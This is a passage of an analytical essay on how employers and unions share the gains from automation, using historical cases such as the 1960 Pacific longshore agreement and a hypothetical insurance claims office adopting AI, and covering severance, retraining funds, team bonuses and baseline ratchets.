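Negotiators reached a deal on August 25. It raised base pay by 100,000 won a month and gave each worker 15 Hyundai shares and a bonus of 400 percent of monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won. The published terms include neither the 30 percent profit share nor the job guarantee. On robots, Hyundai promised to share information about new projects and to work with the union in responding to industry changes, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*. It will also hire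 500 technical workers for its Korean production lines, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028, according to 최 (2026), in *현대차, 임협 111일만에 잠정합의⋯성과금 400%+1270만원*.

The hiring promise is the closest the union came to a job guarantee. The promised hires equal a little over 1 percent of the membership, and the last of them will arrive in the year that the first robots start work in Georgia. On August 31, 61.55 percent of those voting approved the deal. *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) points out that this was 48.4 percent of all members, because 8,472 people didn't vote.

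The union was probably in a weak position on robots because Hyundai will use them first in the United States. A strike in Korea can halt production there, but it can't stop the company from installing robots in Georgia. Even a full no-layoff guarantee would let Hyundai move production to Georgia while its Korean workforce shrank through retirement. The company plans to raise the Georgia plant's capacity from under 100,000 vehicles a year to more than 500,000 by 2028.

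The deal also raises the retirement age from 60 to 65 if the law changes. Workers who stay five years longer leave fewer vacancies, so a no-layoff guarantee will cost Hyundai more if the union later wins one.

### Retraining and transfers

An employer with vacancies can move displaced workers into them. UNITE HERE, a North American union of hotel and casino workers, negotiates clauses that keep jobs created by new technology within the unionised workforce and require the employer to pay for the training. The software at the claims office creates only three jobs, for people who check its output, so under a similar clause three of the 40 clerks would get jobs.

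The other 37 would have to learn something another employer wants. The American meatpacking company Armour tried to help workers do this after it began closing old plants. In 1959, it agreed with its two unions to pay one cent into an automation fund for every hundredweight of product it shipped, until the fund reached $500,000. A committee of managers and union officials, with a chairman from outside, used the money to study how to retrain and relocate people whose plants had closed.

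Armour closed its Oklahoma City plant in 1960, and about 170 of the workers took tests to see which new trades might suit them. The testers thought only about 60 would benefit from training. They told most of the others that their best chance was casual manual work. Many claims clerks would probably do better on such tests, since they already work with computers. But the most obvious new jobs for them are clerical ones, which the same kind of software can also do.

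If retraining meant six months on full pay and a $5,000 course, it would cost $35,000 a person, or $1.4 million for all 40 clerks. If training suited the same proportion as in Oklahoma City, about 14 would benefit and the other 26 would need something else.

### Severance for jobs lost to technology

Workers can receive severance even if their employer has no vacancy for them or they fail an aptitude test. The Culinary Union, a UNITE HERE branch that represents about 60,000 hospitality workers in Las Vegas and Reno, has one of the clearest severance clauses for automation. Its 2023 contracts with the big casino companies pay $2,000 for each year of service to anyone who loses a job to technology, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract* (2023). Employers must also extend displaced workers' health and pension benefits, give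 six months' notice of new technology, and offer training to the workers it affects.

At the claims office, $2,000 is less than two weeks' pay. If the 40 newest clerks averaged three years' service, they would get an average of $6,000 each, or $240,000 in total, which is less than two months of the net gain. A clerk with 20 years' service would get $40,000. Tying severance to service makes sense because people who have spent longest in a job usually find it hardest to earn as much elsewhere, but it means that recent hires, whom employers tend to lay off first, get the least.

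The clause also requires someone to decide whether technology eliminated a job, which is harder with AI because the software improves after the employer installs it. In the Culinary Union's *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers*, secretary-treasurer Ted Pappageorge says the protections still apply if a system has no effect on jobs at first but eliminates some later.

A fall in business makes the cause even harder to identify. Suppose the insurers send 10 percent fewer claims in the year that the system arrives. The office now needs only 144 of its 200 clerks, so 56 are surplus. The lower volume alone would have made 20 clerks surplus, so the software would account for the other 36 job losses. But the software alone would have eliminated 40 jobs. Both counts are correct, and four people's severance depends on which one the firm uses. The simplest solution is to pay severance to everyone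 the office lays off within, say, two years of installing the system.

Such clauses have spread quickly. UNITE HERE began bargaining for them nationally in 2018, and Marriott workers in several cities won theirs after a strike of more than 100 days. About a quarter of the union's members had technology rights in their contracts by the end of 2019, and about two thirds do today, according to *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026). The article appeared in a left-wing newspaper and summarises the union's own report, so it is better evidence of how far the clauses have spread than of how well they work.

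One of its examples does show how a contract can change an employer's calculation. When casinos installed automatic drink dispensers, cocktail servers documented the bartending work they were still doing. Arbitrators gave the union the largest awards in its history, and the machines became unprofitable.

New York's main hotel contract, which runs from July 2026 to June 2034, requires employers to give 120 days' notice and bargain before introducing technology, according to the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council's *Enhanced job security*. The previous contract let employers introduce technology without the union's consent. Workers can bargain with more force while they are still employed, so advance notice may be worth more than a larger severance payment.

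### The longshore agreement of 1960

The most famous automation fund covered longshoremen, who load and unload ships, on the US Pacific coast. The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had won strict rules about how employers could organise their work. According to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a crew in a ship's hold normally had eight men even when the job needed two or four, so half of them often drank coffee and played cards while the others worked. By the late 1950s, the union's leaders expected machines to come whatever they did, and its president, Harry Bridges, decided to sell the rules while employers would still pay for them.

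The *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization*, which the employers' Pacific Maritime Association signed with the union on October 18, 1960, contains the full terms. Employers could now bring in labour-saving machinery and decide how to use it, subject to arbitration. They no longer had to limit each load to 2,100 pounds when the method of work had changed. Longshoremen stopped unpacking and repacking cargo that arrived ready to load, and the minimum crew in the hold fell from eight to four. The union kept a ban on "speed-up", which the agreement defined as an onerous workload for the individual worker, not higher output from machines or better organisation.

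In return, the employers paid $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years. With the $1.5 million they had set aside under a 1959 trial agreement, the fund totaled $29 million. The two sides ran it jointly and divided it between a wage guarantee and payments for workers who retired, died or became disabled.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes how the fund set aside $11 million to guarantee longshoremen the equivalent of 35 hours' pay a week. Every four weeks, its trustees worked out the average hours of each group of workers in a port. If machines or the new work rules had pushed the average below 140 hours, the fund paid for the missing hours at $2.857 each. At an average of 110 hours, for example, a man would receive about $86, less any unemployment insurance or earnings from another job.

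The guarantee did not apply when hours fell because trade was bad. To tell whether trade or machines had reduced hours, the trustees compared each port's cargo with its average for 1959 and 1960. If the fund's $5 million a year was too little, the trustees would cut every benefit in proportion, so workers carried the risk that machines would eliminate more work than expected.

Only fully registered longshoremen and clerks who already worked on the docks were eligible, so casual workers, men with lower registration and future recruits got nothing. To qualify for the wage guarantee, a man needed three years of full registration. He also had to be available for work and to have worked at least 93 percent of his group's average hours.

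The retirement payment was the most generous benefit. A longshoreman with 25 years' service received $7,920 on top of his pension, either as a lump sum at 65 or in monthly payments if he retired between 62 and 65. That was about a year and a half's pay at the basic wage for a 35-hour week. It gave older men a reason to retire and make room for younger ones, much like the $40,000 buyouts at the claims office.

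Employers could reduce their payments by up to $13,650 for each day of an illegal work stoppage, roughly the daily share of their annual $5 million, and didn't have to make up the money later. A similar clause at the claims office would cut about $2,050 a day from a $750,000 annual contribution, giving the clerks' union a strong reason to settle disputes about the software by arbitration.

### What happened to the money

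More than a third of the members voted against the deal, and many of the critics were younger men. One critic, the longshoreman and well-known writer Eric Hoffer, argued that his generation had no right to sell working conditions it had inherited from the previous one.

For several years, workers hardly needed the guarantee, because trade was booming. When the agreement ended in 1966, the fund still held $13 million. The money was meant to protect workers from machines, but Carlsson reports that the union voted to pay most of it as a $1,200 bonus to each of 10,000 full-time longshoremen, who still had jobs.

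The two sides dropped the wage guarantee from the next contract. They raised the employers' contribution to $6.9 million a year and the retirement payment to $13,000, according to *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979). A man who kept working after qualifying for the full payment lost $83.33 of it each month, up to $3,000.

The timing was bad because shipping companies were switching to containers, large steel boxes that cranes lift straight from ship to truck or train. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* cites an estimate, from a book co-written by a union official, that containers cut the work of unloading and loading a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850. Longshore hours on the coast fell from 26.7 million in 1966 to 19.7 million in 1970, even though the ports handled more cargo.

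In July 1971, the union began its first coastwide strike in 23 years, largely over lost work and who should pack containers. The strike closed the ports for 134 days in all. The settlement brought back a guarantee, now of 36 paid hours a week for fully registered men and 18 for those with lower registration. Employers had to pay up to $5.2 million a year towards it, raised by a $1 tax on each ton of cargo in containers that other workers had packed near the port. A federal judge struck down the tax in May 1972. In 1973, the employers promised not to cut the registered workforce except through attrition, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975*.

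The employers laid off no registered longshoremen, according to a 1979 book by Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, which Air Freight News summarises in *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023). The number of registered men fell by 10 percent between 1960 and 1970, from 16,002 to 14,381. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, where the union resisted machines for longer, it fell by 35 percent. Fairley had reason to defend the agreement because he had helped to negotiate it, and growing trade with Asia also protected the western ports. The decline looks worse when measured in hours worked, which by 1977 were half their 1960 level.

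Workers whose jobs are safe have much less reason to fear machines that do the heavy lifting, and some longshoremen came to want more of them. In 1963, their union complained that employers were making men work harder instead of buying equipment, and in 1965 an arbitrator ordered the employers to supply more forklifts and winches.

### How much of the saving the longshoremen received

Carlsson puts the employers' savings from 1960 to 1966 at about $200 million and the workers' gain at about $29 million, or around 15 percent of the savings. He doesn't say where the $200 million comes from, but it can be checked against Keesling's figures. For each year, Keesling worked out how many hours the cargo moved would have needed at 1960 productivity, then multiplied the hours saved by that year's labour cost. This gave savings of almost $4.1 billion by 1977.

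The same method puts the savings up to mid-1966 at about $130 million, so the $29 million fund was a little under a quarter of them. From then until mid-1971, the savings come to roughly $700 million, and employers contributed $34.5 million, or about 5 percent. The parties had fixed the payments in dollars, and nobody had foreseen how much containers would save.

Both estimates are rough. They leave out the enormous cost of cranes and new ships, the value of getting a ship out of port in a day instead of a week, and the gains that workers received as wages. Output per hour rose by 40 percent between 1960 and 1966, but the hourly cost of labour rose by about 43 percent. Employers therefore paid $5.02 in labour for each ton of cargo in 1966, compared with $4.94 in 1960, though this was much less than they would have paid at the new wages under the old rules.

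The labour cost per ton of cargo fell to $3.46 by 1970. Employers received most of their gain in years when the longshoremen had no wage guarantee.

A fixed payment protects workers if the savings are lower than expected, but gives them no share of the extra if the savings are much higher. The fund at the claims office could combine a minimum annual payment with a percentage of the net gain above an agreed level.

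### A royalty on every record

Automation often eliminates jobs at firms other than the one that sells the new technology. In the early 1940s, American musicians were losing work because radio stations, bars and dance halls could play records instead of hiring a band. Most of these musicians had never worked for a record company, so a severance clause in the record companies' contracts would not have helped them.

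The musicians' union, the American Federation of Musicians, told its members to stop making records from August 1, 1942. Decca gave in about a year later, and the other two big companies, Columbia and Victor, followed in November 1944. All three agreed to pay a small royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians to give free public concerts. In 1947, Congress barred employers from paying into funds that a union controlled alone. After a second recording ban in 1948, the companies moved the royalties to the new Music Performance Trust Fund, which had an independent trustee.

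The royalty was easy to calculate because it required only a count of records, and nobody had to work out which record had replaced which band. Armour's payment of one cent per hundredweight was equally easy to calculate. To raise $750,000 a year this way, the claims office would pay about $1.04 a claim. If every claims contractor paid the same amount per claim into one fund, the fund could also help agency workers who lost their jobs because the office's own clerks now had time to do the agency's work.

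The musicians who made the records were less happy with the arrangement. In the 1950s, the union diverted some of their raises into the trust fund, and in 1958 a group in Los Angeles set up a rival organisation. The 160 clerks who stay at the claims office could easily feel the same about a fund for the 40 who leave.

### A fund for the claims office

If the owners pay half of the net gain into a fund for five years, the total is $3.75 million, or $93,750 for each of the 40 displaced clerks, which is nearly 19 months' pay. A clerk who needs six months to find a new job, and then earns 20 percent less than before, loses $84,000 over the five years, so the payment covers the whole loss. A clerk who takes two years to find a job at that lower pay loses $156,000, and the payment covers 60 percent of it.

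The table compares this with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Cost to the owners | What each of the 40 clerks gets |
|---|---|---|
| No layoffs, 30 resignations a year | $1.6 million | Keeps the job or leaves by choice |
| No layoffs, 15 resignations a year | $3.2 million | Keeps the job or leaves by choice |
| Six months' retraining on full pay | $1.4 million | $30,000 in wages and a $5,000 course |
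| $2,000 per year of service, three years on average | $0.24 million | $6,000 |
| Half the net gain for five years | $3.75 million | $93,750 |

If people resign at the usual rate, a no-layoff guarantee costs the owners less than half as much as the fund, and the clerks keep their wages. The fund protects clerks better when few people are resigning, or when the office loses its contract or closes and no jobs remain there. An agreement could promise no layoffs for the first 16 months and use the fund to pay anyone who is still surplus after that.

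The money also arrives too slowly. A clerk laid off on the first day needs it immediately, but after a year the fund holds only $750,000, or $18,750 for each person. The longshore employers had put aside $1.5 million before the main agreement began. The owners of the claims office could likewise pay the first two years' contributions before the system goes live.

If the insurers push the price of a claim down to $22.92 after two years, the net gain falls to zero and the clerks' half of it is worth nothing. Each clerk would end up with $37,500 instead of $93,750. Fixed payments of $750,000 a year would protect the 40 clerks, but for the three years after the price drop the owners would have to make those payments out of a profit of $1.8 million.

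The fund also competes with the bonus for the clerks who stay. If the owners will give up only half of the net gain, each dollar for the displaced clerks is a dollar less for the other 160. Splitting the $750,000 a year equally between the two groups would give each displaced clerk $46,875 over five years and each remaining clerk about $2,340 a year. The clerks who stay will outnumber the displaced clerks by four to one when the union votes, so negotiators should settle the split before anyone knows who will lose a job.

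They should also decide in advance what happens to money left in the fund. The longshoremen divided theirs among themselves just before the containers arrived. The claims office can expect newer versions of its software to eliminate more jobs, so it should keep any surplus for the next clerks displaced.

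## Keeping the reward meaningful when many people share it

Once the claims office has provided for the 40 clerks who leave, it still has to decide what it wants from the other 160 in return for their bonus. Giving them a share of the gain is fair whatever they do next, but the owners have more reason to do so if it encourages the clerks to work better or help improve the software. A bonus split among 160 people may not have either effect.

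Suppose a clerk saves one extra hour of work, worth $33.33. Under an Improshare plan, the workers' half is $16.67, and each of the 160 clerks gets about 10 cents. A clerk who saved 90 hours in a year, 5 percent of working time, would earn a bonus of $9.38. If all 160 did the same, and the office turned the hours into money, each would earn $1,500. But a clerk who saved no hours while the other 159 each saved 90 would still earn $1,491. This is the free-rider problem, in which people have little reason to contribute because the reward is split among many people regardless of what each one does.

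### Why no sharing formula solves it

The general result comes from the economist Bengt Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which considers a group whose total output is visible but whose individual contributions are not, so pay can depend only on the total. A further condition, which Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls budget balance, is that the members' shares always add up to exactly what the team produces.

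Each member works until the extra pay they would get no longer justifies the extra effort. The team as a whole does best if each member works until the extra output no longer justifies the extra effort. Those two points are the same only if every member's pay rises by a full dollar whenever output rises by a dollar, so a team of 160 would have to pay out $160 for each extra dollar it produced. Therefore, no way of dividing the output can get everyone to work as hard as would be best for all of them.

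Holmstrom's remedy is to drop budget balance and let an outsider, such as the firm's owner, keep the money when the team falls short. The claims office could pay its clerks $750,000 if they met a yearly target and nothing if they missed it by an hour. A clerk whose slacking caused the miss would lose $4,690 instead of $9. But the owners would save $750,000 whenever the clerks just missed, and a flu outbreak could cost everyone the bonus. In theory, too, the remedy doesn't generally work when team members dislike risk, as Rasmusen (1987) found in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*. Among contracts that do balance the budget, he found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a bad result, works in the widest range of cases, but a union seems very unlikely to sign one.

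### Whether colleagues keep each other working

In Holmstrom's model, team members care only about their own pay and effort, but real colleagues also watch and help one another and mind what the others think of them. *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (Kandel and Lazear, 1992) analyses how shame, guilt and mutual monitoring can restore the motivation that free riding removes. Shame requires colleagues who can see what a person does, while guilt can work even when nobody is watching.

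Peer pressure has a free-rider problem of its own. A clerk who persuades a slacking colleague to save 90 hours a year has an awkward conversation and earns the same $9.38. But people often do more for their colleagues than such sums would predict. *Letting Down the Team*, by Babcock, Bedard and colleagues, reports two field experiments in which people worked as if an extra dollar for a teammate was worth between two thirds of a dollar and two dollars to themselves. If a clerk felt that way about all 159 colleagues, saving an extra hour would seem worth at least $11 instead of 10 cents. However, the teammates in the experiments had chances to meet repeatedly, and few people care that much about someone they hardly know.

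Freeman, Kruse and Blasi (2010), in *Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism*, asked workers what they do when a colleague slacks off. About 2,200 answers came from a national survey of Americans and about 38,000 from 14 companies that shared profits, savings or stock with their staff. Most people thought they could spot slacking. In the national survey, 77 percent gave a score of 7 or more out of 10 for how easily they could see how well colleagues were working.

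Employees at some of the companies also reported what they had done in the past. Of the 59 percent who had seen a colleague slack off for a long time, 46 percent had told a manager, 34 percent had talked to the colleague and 29 percent had done nothing. People who would hesitate to act mostly said it was the supervisor's job or the colleague would resent it. Only 8 percent expected somebody else to deal with it. Among those who did act, 36 percent said the colleague had improved and 35 percent said the colleague had resented it.

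Workers with a share in the company's results were somewhat more willing to step in. The link was strongest in workplaces with fewer than ten people and close to zero in those with 100 to 999, which would include the claims office. Workers with a small profit share were less willing to step in than workers with none, but willingness rose with the size of the bonus. Freeman and colleagues suggest that fear of resentment deters people who have only a little at stake.

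One company let researchers run the survey before and after it introduced a profit-sharing plan. The share of staff who said they were likely to talk to a slacking colleague rose from 42 to 55 percent in six months, but the share who said they would do nothing stayed at 34 percent, and most other answers barely changed. There was no comparison company.

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and most of it was collected at a single point in time. Shared pay was associated with more willingness to hold colleagues to account only where the company also offered things like training and job security and didn't supervise people closely. Elsewhere, it was associated with less willingness. An office that cuts 40 jobs and logs every claim its clerks handle would therefore be among the places where a shared bonus does least to encourage colleagues to hold each other to account.

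### Continental Airlines

Staff at Continental Airlines responded to a bonus shared by 35,000 people. In 1994, the airline had the worst average punctuality ranking of the ten that the US Department of Transportation compared. From February 1995, it paid its hourly staff $65 each for every month it finished in the top five. The first payment cost $2.3 million, according to Aviation Week's *Continental*. *Quality Disclosure and Gaming* (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2011) reports that staff earned the bonus in ten of the first 12 months.

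When Continental introduced the bonus, it also left more time between flights and replaced or moved the senior manager at every airport. To separate the effect of the bonus from these changes, the 2000 version of *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* compared airports where the staff were eligible with airports where they weren't. In the 2001 version, Knez and Simester conclude that the bonus did improve performance. They attribute this to employees working in autonomous groups, whose members could monitor one another.

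That explanation fits an airline better than a claims office, where clerks mostly settle claims separately. A plane can't leave until the bags are loaded and the passengers are on board, so one slow worker holds up everyone else at the gate, and they all know who it was.

Four other airlines copied the idea, with worse results. TWA's staff earned their bonus in four of the first 12 months. American, US Airways and United set the target at first or second place. By then the ranking had grown to include 17 to 20 airlines, and two small Hawaiian carriers were nearly always at the top. In the first year, United's staff earned one monthly bonus, and staff at American and US Airways earned none.

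The ranking counted a flight as late only if it arrived at least 15 minutes behind schedule. At Continental, flights that were about to miss that limit by a minute or so took 13 percent less time to taxi to the gate than flights with short delays. Forbes and colleagues found the same pattern at TWA, and signs that some of the improvement came from false reporting. They found neither at the three airlines with unreachable targets or at airlines without a bonus. This is fairly good evidence that a small payment shared by thousands of people can change how they work, including in ways the company didn't want. Continental evidently thought the bonus worth keeping, since it was still paying $65 or $100 a month in 2006, according to AviationPros' *Continental Expands Rewards for Being on Time* (2006).

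### Randomised trials in bakeries and banks

Trials that assign bonuses randomly give cleaner evidence, but they involve much smaller groups. *Team Incentives and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial at a German bakery chain with 193 shops and about seven employees in each. From April to June 2014, staff in 97 randomly chosen shops could earn a monthly team bonus. A shop that met its sales target got €100, plus €50 for each percentage point above it, up to €300. The staff divided the money according to hours worked.

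Sales rose by about 3 percent compared with the other shops. Customers didn't spend more per visit, so the shops must have served more people, probably because queues were shorter. One employee can take the money while another hands over the bread, or staff on a quiet shift can make sandwiches for the busy one after it. Each dollar of bonus, including the extra that managers earned, brought in $3.80 of sales and $2.10 of profit. The chain then extended the bonus to every shop, and the gap between the two groups closed.

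The bonus had less effect in shops that already beat their targets easily. About 30 percent of the staff were "mini-jobbers", who earn up to €450 a month tax-free, and the chain left them out because a bonus would have made their pay taxable. The bonus had no effect in the half of the shops that relied most on mini-jobbers. Eligible colleagues evidently couldn't motivate them, and the published version of the study (2017) concludes that peer pressure did little to overcome free riding. Larger shops responded at least as well as smaller ones, but even a large bakery shop has far fewer than 160 staff.

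The newest trial took place at a German bank that sells foreign currency. According to the plan Alfitian and Thon (2025) registered in *Team incentives at work*, 38 branches with 163 employees could earn a bonus from June to August 2025, and 39 branches could not. Each sale above €400 added as much as €2.60 to the branch's pot. At the end of the three months, the regular staff divided the pot according to hours worked. Alfitian and Thon (2026), in *Who Responds to Team Incentives*, report that the average transaction grew by 3.8 percent. The effect was stronger when more people were on duty, which again suggests that colleagues were helping each other. The gain came mainly from employees who hadn't been top performers, and the top performers didn't respond.

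If 160 clerks at the claims office worked 3 percent faster, they would free 8,640 hours a year, worth $288,000. That wouldn't pay for the bonus, which is $750,000, or half of the net gain from the AI system.

### What the bonus can buy when software does the task

Bakery staff sold more by working faster, but a clerk who works faster with the AI system may only be approving its mistakes more quickly, and colleagues can't easily see whether someone read a claim before approving it. The office gains more if clerks report which claims the system gets wrong, suggest better ways to use it and accept changes to their jobs. In the earlier example, this help was worth $1.2 million a year.

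A large shared pool rewards ideas better than effort. Suppose a clerk notices that the system requests a document it already has, and fixing this saves one minute on each of the 720,000 claims. That is 12,000 hours, worth $400,000, and under Improshare each of the 160 clerks, including the one who spotted the problem, would get $1,250 a year. The reward for a clerk's own effort shrinks as the group grows, but the reward for an idea that everybody can use does not, because the saving grows as fast as the number of people sharing it.

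The risk of a layoff can still keep the clerk quiet. Saving 12,000 hours makes nearly seven of the 160 jobs unnecessary. If the office laid those people off at random, each clerk would have a 4 percent chance of losing the job. At the earlier estimate of $84,000 for a lost job, the expected loss is about $3,500, nearly three times the first year's bonus. The bonus can encourage suggestions like this only if the office also promises that they won't lead to layoffs.

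Workers may also be tempted to keep a shortcut private. A clerk who finds a way to save 90 hours a year with AI can hide it and take the time as rest. If the clerk shares the method and all 160 clerks adopt it, each earns $1,500, or $16.67 for each hour of rest given up. Clerks who value an hour of rest at more than half their hourly wage will keep the method to themselves.

There is little evidence on whether shared bonuses bring in suggestions. Kaiser Steel's workers, who offered many, had a job guarantee as well as a bonus, and Scanlon plans have committees to act on suggestions. Continental set up a hotline that answered suggestions within 48 hours, according to AirlineGeeks' *The Continental Turnaround*, an enthusiasts' account. In each case, it is impossible to tell how much the money contributed and how much came from someone listening. *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical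 Team Tasks*, the closest experimental evidence, found in field experiments with more than 5,000 participants that bonuses improved teams' performance on work that requires thought, even when the teams were already strongly motivated. This suggests bonuses could help with the judgement work left to the clerks, but it doesn't show that people will reveal what they know when they might lose their jobs as a result.

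A shared bonus more easily persuades workers to accept change when they decide together. A clerk who votes on a new version of the system weighs the whole bonus against the whole disruption, and can't free ride by leaving the change to others. The profit-sharing weavers at American Velvet, for example, accepted more looms through their union.

A shared bonus may be least likely to motivate experts. The bank's best sellers ignored their shared bonus, and the most skilled customer-support agents gained little from their AI assistant. The claims office could give its best clerks paid time to write down how they handle difficult claims. Paying them a percentage of what each idea saves would be riskier, because it could make clerks secretive, as Joseph Scanlon feared individual bonuses would.

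### Group size and payment dates

Small groups reward effort better, but large ones give people a reason to share what they learn. The table compares three ways to divide the clerks' half of the savings, assuming the 160 clerks work in 16 teams of ten. The last two columns show what a clerk earns from a shortcut that saves each user 90 hours a year.

| How the clerks' half is divided | One extra hour of effort | Shortcut used by own team only | Shortcut used by the whole office |
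|---|---|---|---|
| Across the whole office | $0.10 | $94 | $1,500 |
| Half by team, half across the office | $0.89 | $797 | $1,500 |
| By team only | $1.67 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

With team pools alone, a clerk gains nothing by showing a shortcut to the other 15 teams, while a single office-wide pool almost eliminates the reward for effort. The mixed version pays nearly nine times as much for an extra hour as the office-wide pool and still gives a clerk about $700 for sharing a shortcut with the other teams. But a team's result depends partly on which claims it gets, so the office would have to adjust each team's baseline for the type of claim.

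Even the mixed version pays only 89 cents for an hour's work, so the team part works mainly by making colleagues notice and help each other. *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* (Freeman, Pan and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for equal shares within teams. In its laboratory experiment, equal sharing produced more team output than paying each person by the piece or giving everything to the winner. The teams should also include everyone whose work affects the result, such as part-timers and the three people who check the system's output, because anyone left out may respond as the bakery's mini-jobbers did.

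None of these studies tested payment frequency on its own. Continental and the bakery paid monthly, the bank paid once after three months, and staff responded in all three cases. At the claims office, half of the net gain is about $390 a month or $1,170 a quarter for each clerk, both more than the $65 that staff at Continental responded to. Quarterly payment is probably better here, because one difficult month can distort the result of a team of ten, and a claim counts as settled only after 90 days. The office can publish the results every month so that clerks can see the bonus building up.

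It should also pay for every hour saved, starting with the first, rather than for reaching a target. A target that is too easy or too hard gives people no reason to try, as the most successful bakery shops and the later airline plans showed. A target just within reach encourages the kind of manipulation that Forbes and colleagues found at Continental.

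## Making the promise believable

The clerks at the claims office will share their shortcuts only if they expect the office to keep paying for them. Suppose one team finds a quicker way to settle claims with the AI system and shows it to the managers. Now that the managers know how fast the work can go, they can raise the standard every team must beat to earn a bonus, or cut the jobs that the quicker method makes unnecessary. If they do, clerks on the other teams will see it and keep their own shortcuts to themselves.

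### The ratchet

An employer uses a ratchet when it tightens the baseline after workers improve, so that the improvement no longer earns them a bonus. At the claims office, the clerks now take 0.4 hours per claim against a baseline of 0.5, and their half of the net gain is worth about $4,690 each a year. If the owners reset the baseline to 0.4, the clerks will earn no bonus for the same performance.

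The owners can probably do this only once. With the net gain at $1.5 million a year if the clerks help and $0.3 million if they don't, the possibilities over three years look like this:

| What happens | Owners' gain | Bonus per clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks help, baseline stays at 0.5 | $2.25 million | $14,060 |
| Clerks help, owners reset the baseline to 0.4 after a year | $3.75 million | $4,690 |
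| Clerks expect the reset and don't help | $0.9 million | nothing |

Owners would reset the baseline if they could take their clerks by surprise. But clerks who have been through a reset before won't help, and the owners end up with $0.9 million. Convincing the clerks that the baseline won't change is therefore worth $1.35 million to the owners over three years, and they should be willing to pay up to that much for a way to make their promise expensive to break.

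A good reputation by itself makes the promise somewhat more believable. An employer who will need the clerks' help with the next version of the software has a reason to treat them fairly over this one. That reason weakens if the next version needs far fewer clerks, because people who are about to leave have little help to withhold.

A yearly reset also lowers what the office pays clerks for an idea. When the whole office adopts the 90-hour shortcut described earlier, each clerk earns $16.67 for every hour of rest given up, as long as the baseline doesn't change. If the baseline resets after one year to include the shortcut, each clerk collects $1,500 once but does the extra work every year. Pay for that work then averages $5.56 an hour over three years and $3.33 over five.

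Job cuts are the bigger threat, so clerks would still have good reason to keep quiet under a plan that fixed the baseline permanently but did not guarantee their jobs.

### What workers keep to themselves

More than a century ago Frederick Taylor, an engineer known for timing factory workers with a stopwatch, complained that they worked slowly on purpose so that employers wouldn't find out how fast a job could be done. He thought they had learned to do this because employers cut the rate per piece when output rose. Taylor had a reason to exaggerate, since he was promoting his own system for setting work standards, but the customer-support managers who spoke to Brynjolfsson and colleagues described the same habit.

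AI makes this kind of secrecy easier because a clerk can use a chatbot on a phone, whereas a factory can see who is using a new machine. In *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) describe "shadow use", in which employees use readily available AI tools outside their employer's systems, as increasingly common. They were studying contract negotiations and didn't measure how many people do this or ask them why. Some may have no approved tool, or find it worse than the one they use at home. Others may fear that a manager will tell them to stop. A sharing plan could solve the problem only for those who hide the tool to avoid handing over the time it saves.

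The larger studies don't settle the motive either. Hardly any of the Danish chatbot users earned more for the time they saved, so they had a reason to keep that time for themselves. Most said they spent it on other tasks, but someone who hides a shortcut from an employer may not mention it in a survey. The developers who held back tasks in METR's second trial did so because they were reluctant to work without AI, which had nothing to do with bonuses or job cuts.

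The clearest statement that fear of job loss discourages workers from helping to improve the work comes from an employer and its unions together. In 1999 Kaiser Permanente, a not-for-profit American health plan that runs its own hospitals and is separate from Kaiser Steel, signed a job security agreement with a group of unions, reproduced in the Labor Management Partnership's *Employment and Income Security Agreement* (1999). The two sides agreed that it was unrealistic to expect employees to help if they would "redesign themselves out of a job" or put their colleagues out of work. This is the opinion of experienced negotiators rather than a measurement, though managers had little to gain by inventing it.

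Even within one organisation, people react to AI differently. In February 2025, about 300 union leaders and 80 Kaiser managers met to prepare for the next contract, and two workshops covered AI. According to Kochan and colleagues, some participants clearly feared for their jobs, others already used AI at work, and others wanted to know how to get a say in it.

The claims office could test why its clerks hide their shortcuts. It could first supply a good approved tool and promise not to punish anyone for having used other tools. If clerks then came forward, they had probably kept quiet because they feared punishment or lacked a decent tool. The office could next choose eight of its 16 teams at random, give them a written job guarantee and a fixed baseline, and give the other eight the same terms three months later. If the first eight reported more shortcuts than the other eight during those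 three months, distrust of the office was part of the reason clerks had hidden them.

### Ways to bind the employer

The cheapest way to make the promise believable is a written formula that sets the baseline and the date when it can change, as Samsung's ten-year bonus agreement does. The claims office could fix its baseline at 0.5 hours for three years and then renegotiate it.

The promise is harder to keep when the software improves faster than expected. Suppose a new version cuts the time per claim to 0.3 hours without any help from the clerks, for the same $0.9 million a year. The net gain rises to $3.9 million, and the clerks' half comes to $16,250 for each of the 120 clerks the office still needs. The owners' half also grows, from $0.75 million to $1.95 million, but they would be strongly tempted to declare the baseline out of date.

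Both sides can agree in advance on a payment for resetting the baseline early, much as Kaiser Steel paid a lump sum to workers who gave up their individual incentives. If the claims office had to pay two years' bonus for an early reset, it would owe $1.5 million on the original figures, the same amount the owners would gain by resetting the baseline after the first year.

A formula for sharing gains is of little use if workers can't check the result, because they still have to take the employer's word for it. Kaiser Permanente's performance sharing plan pays smaller bonuses in regions that miss a financial threshold, called the gate. In *An important update from the Alliance of Health Care Unions* (2026), the union UFCW Local 400 told its members that Kaiser had cut the 2025 bonuses because many regions had missed the gate, and had refused to share the results behind that decision. The union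 expected to see the calculations for its own region about two weeks later. Members could still receive up to $1,000 if they met their other goals. About two thirds of that depended on a cost target that the union believed every region outside Southern California had hit. This is only the union's account, given during a contract fight.

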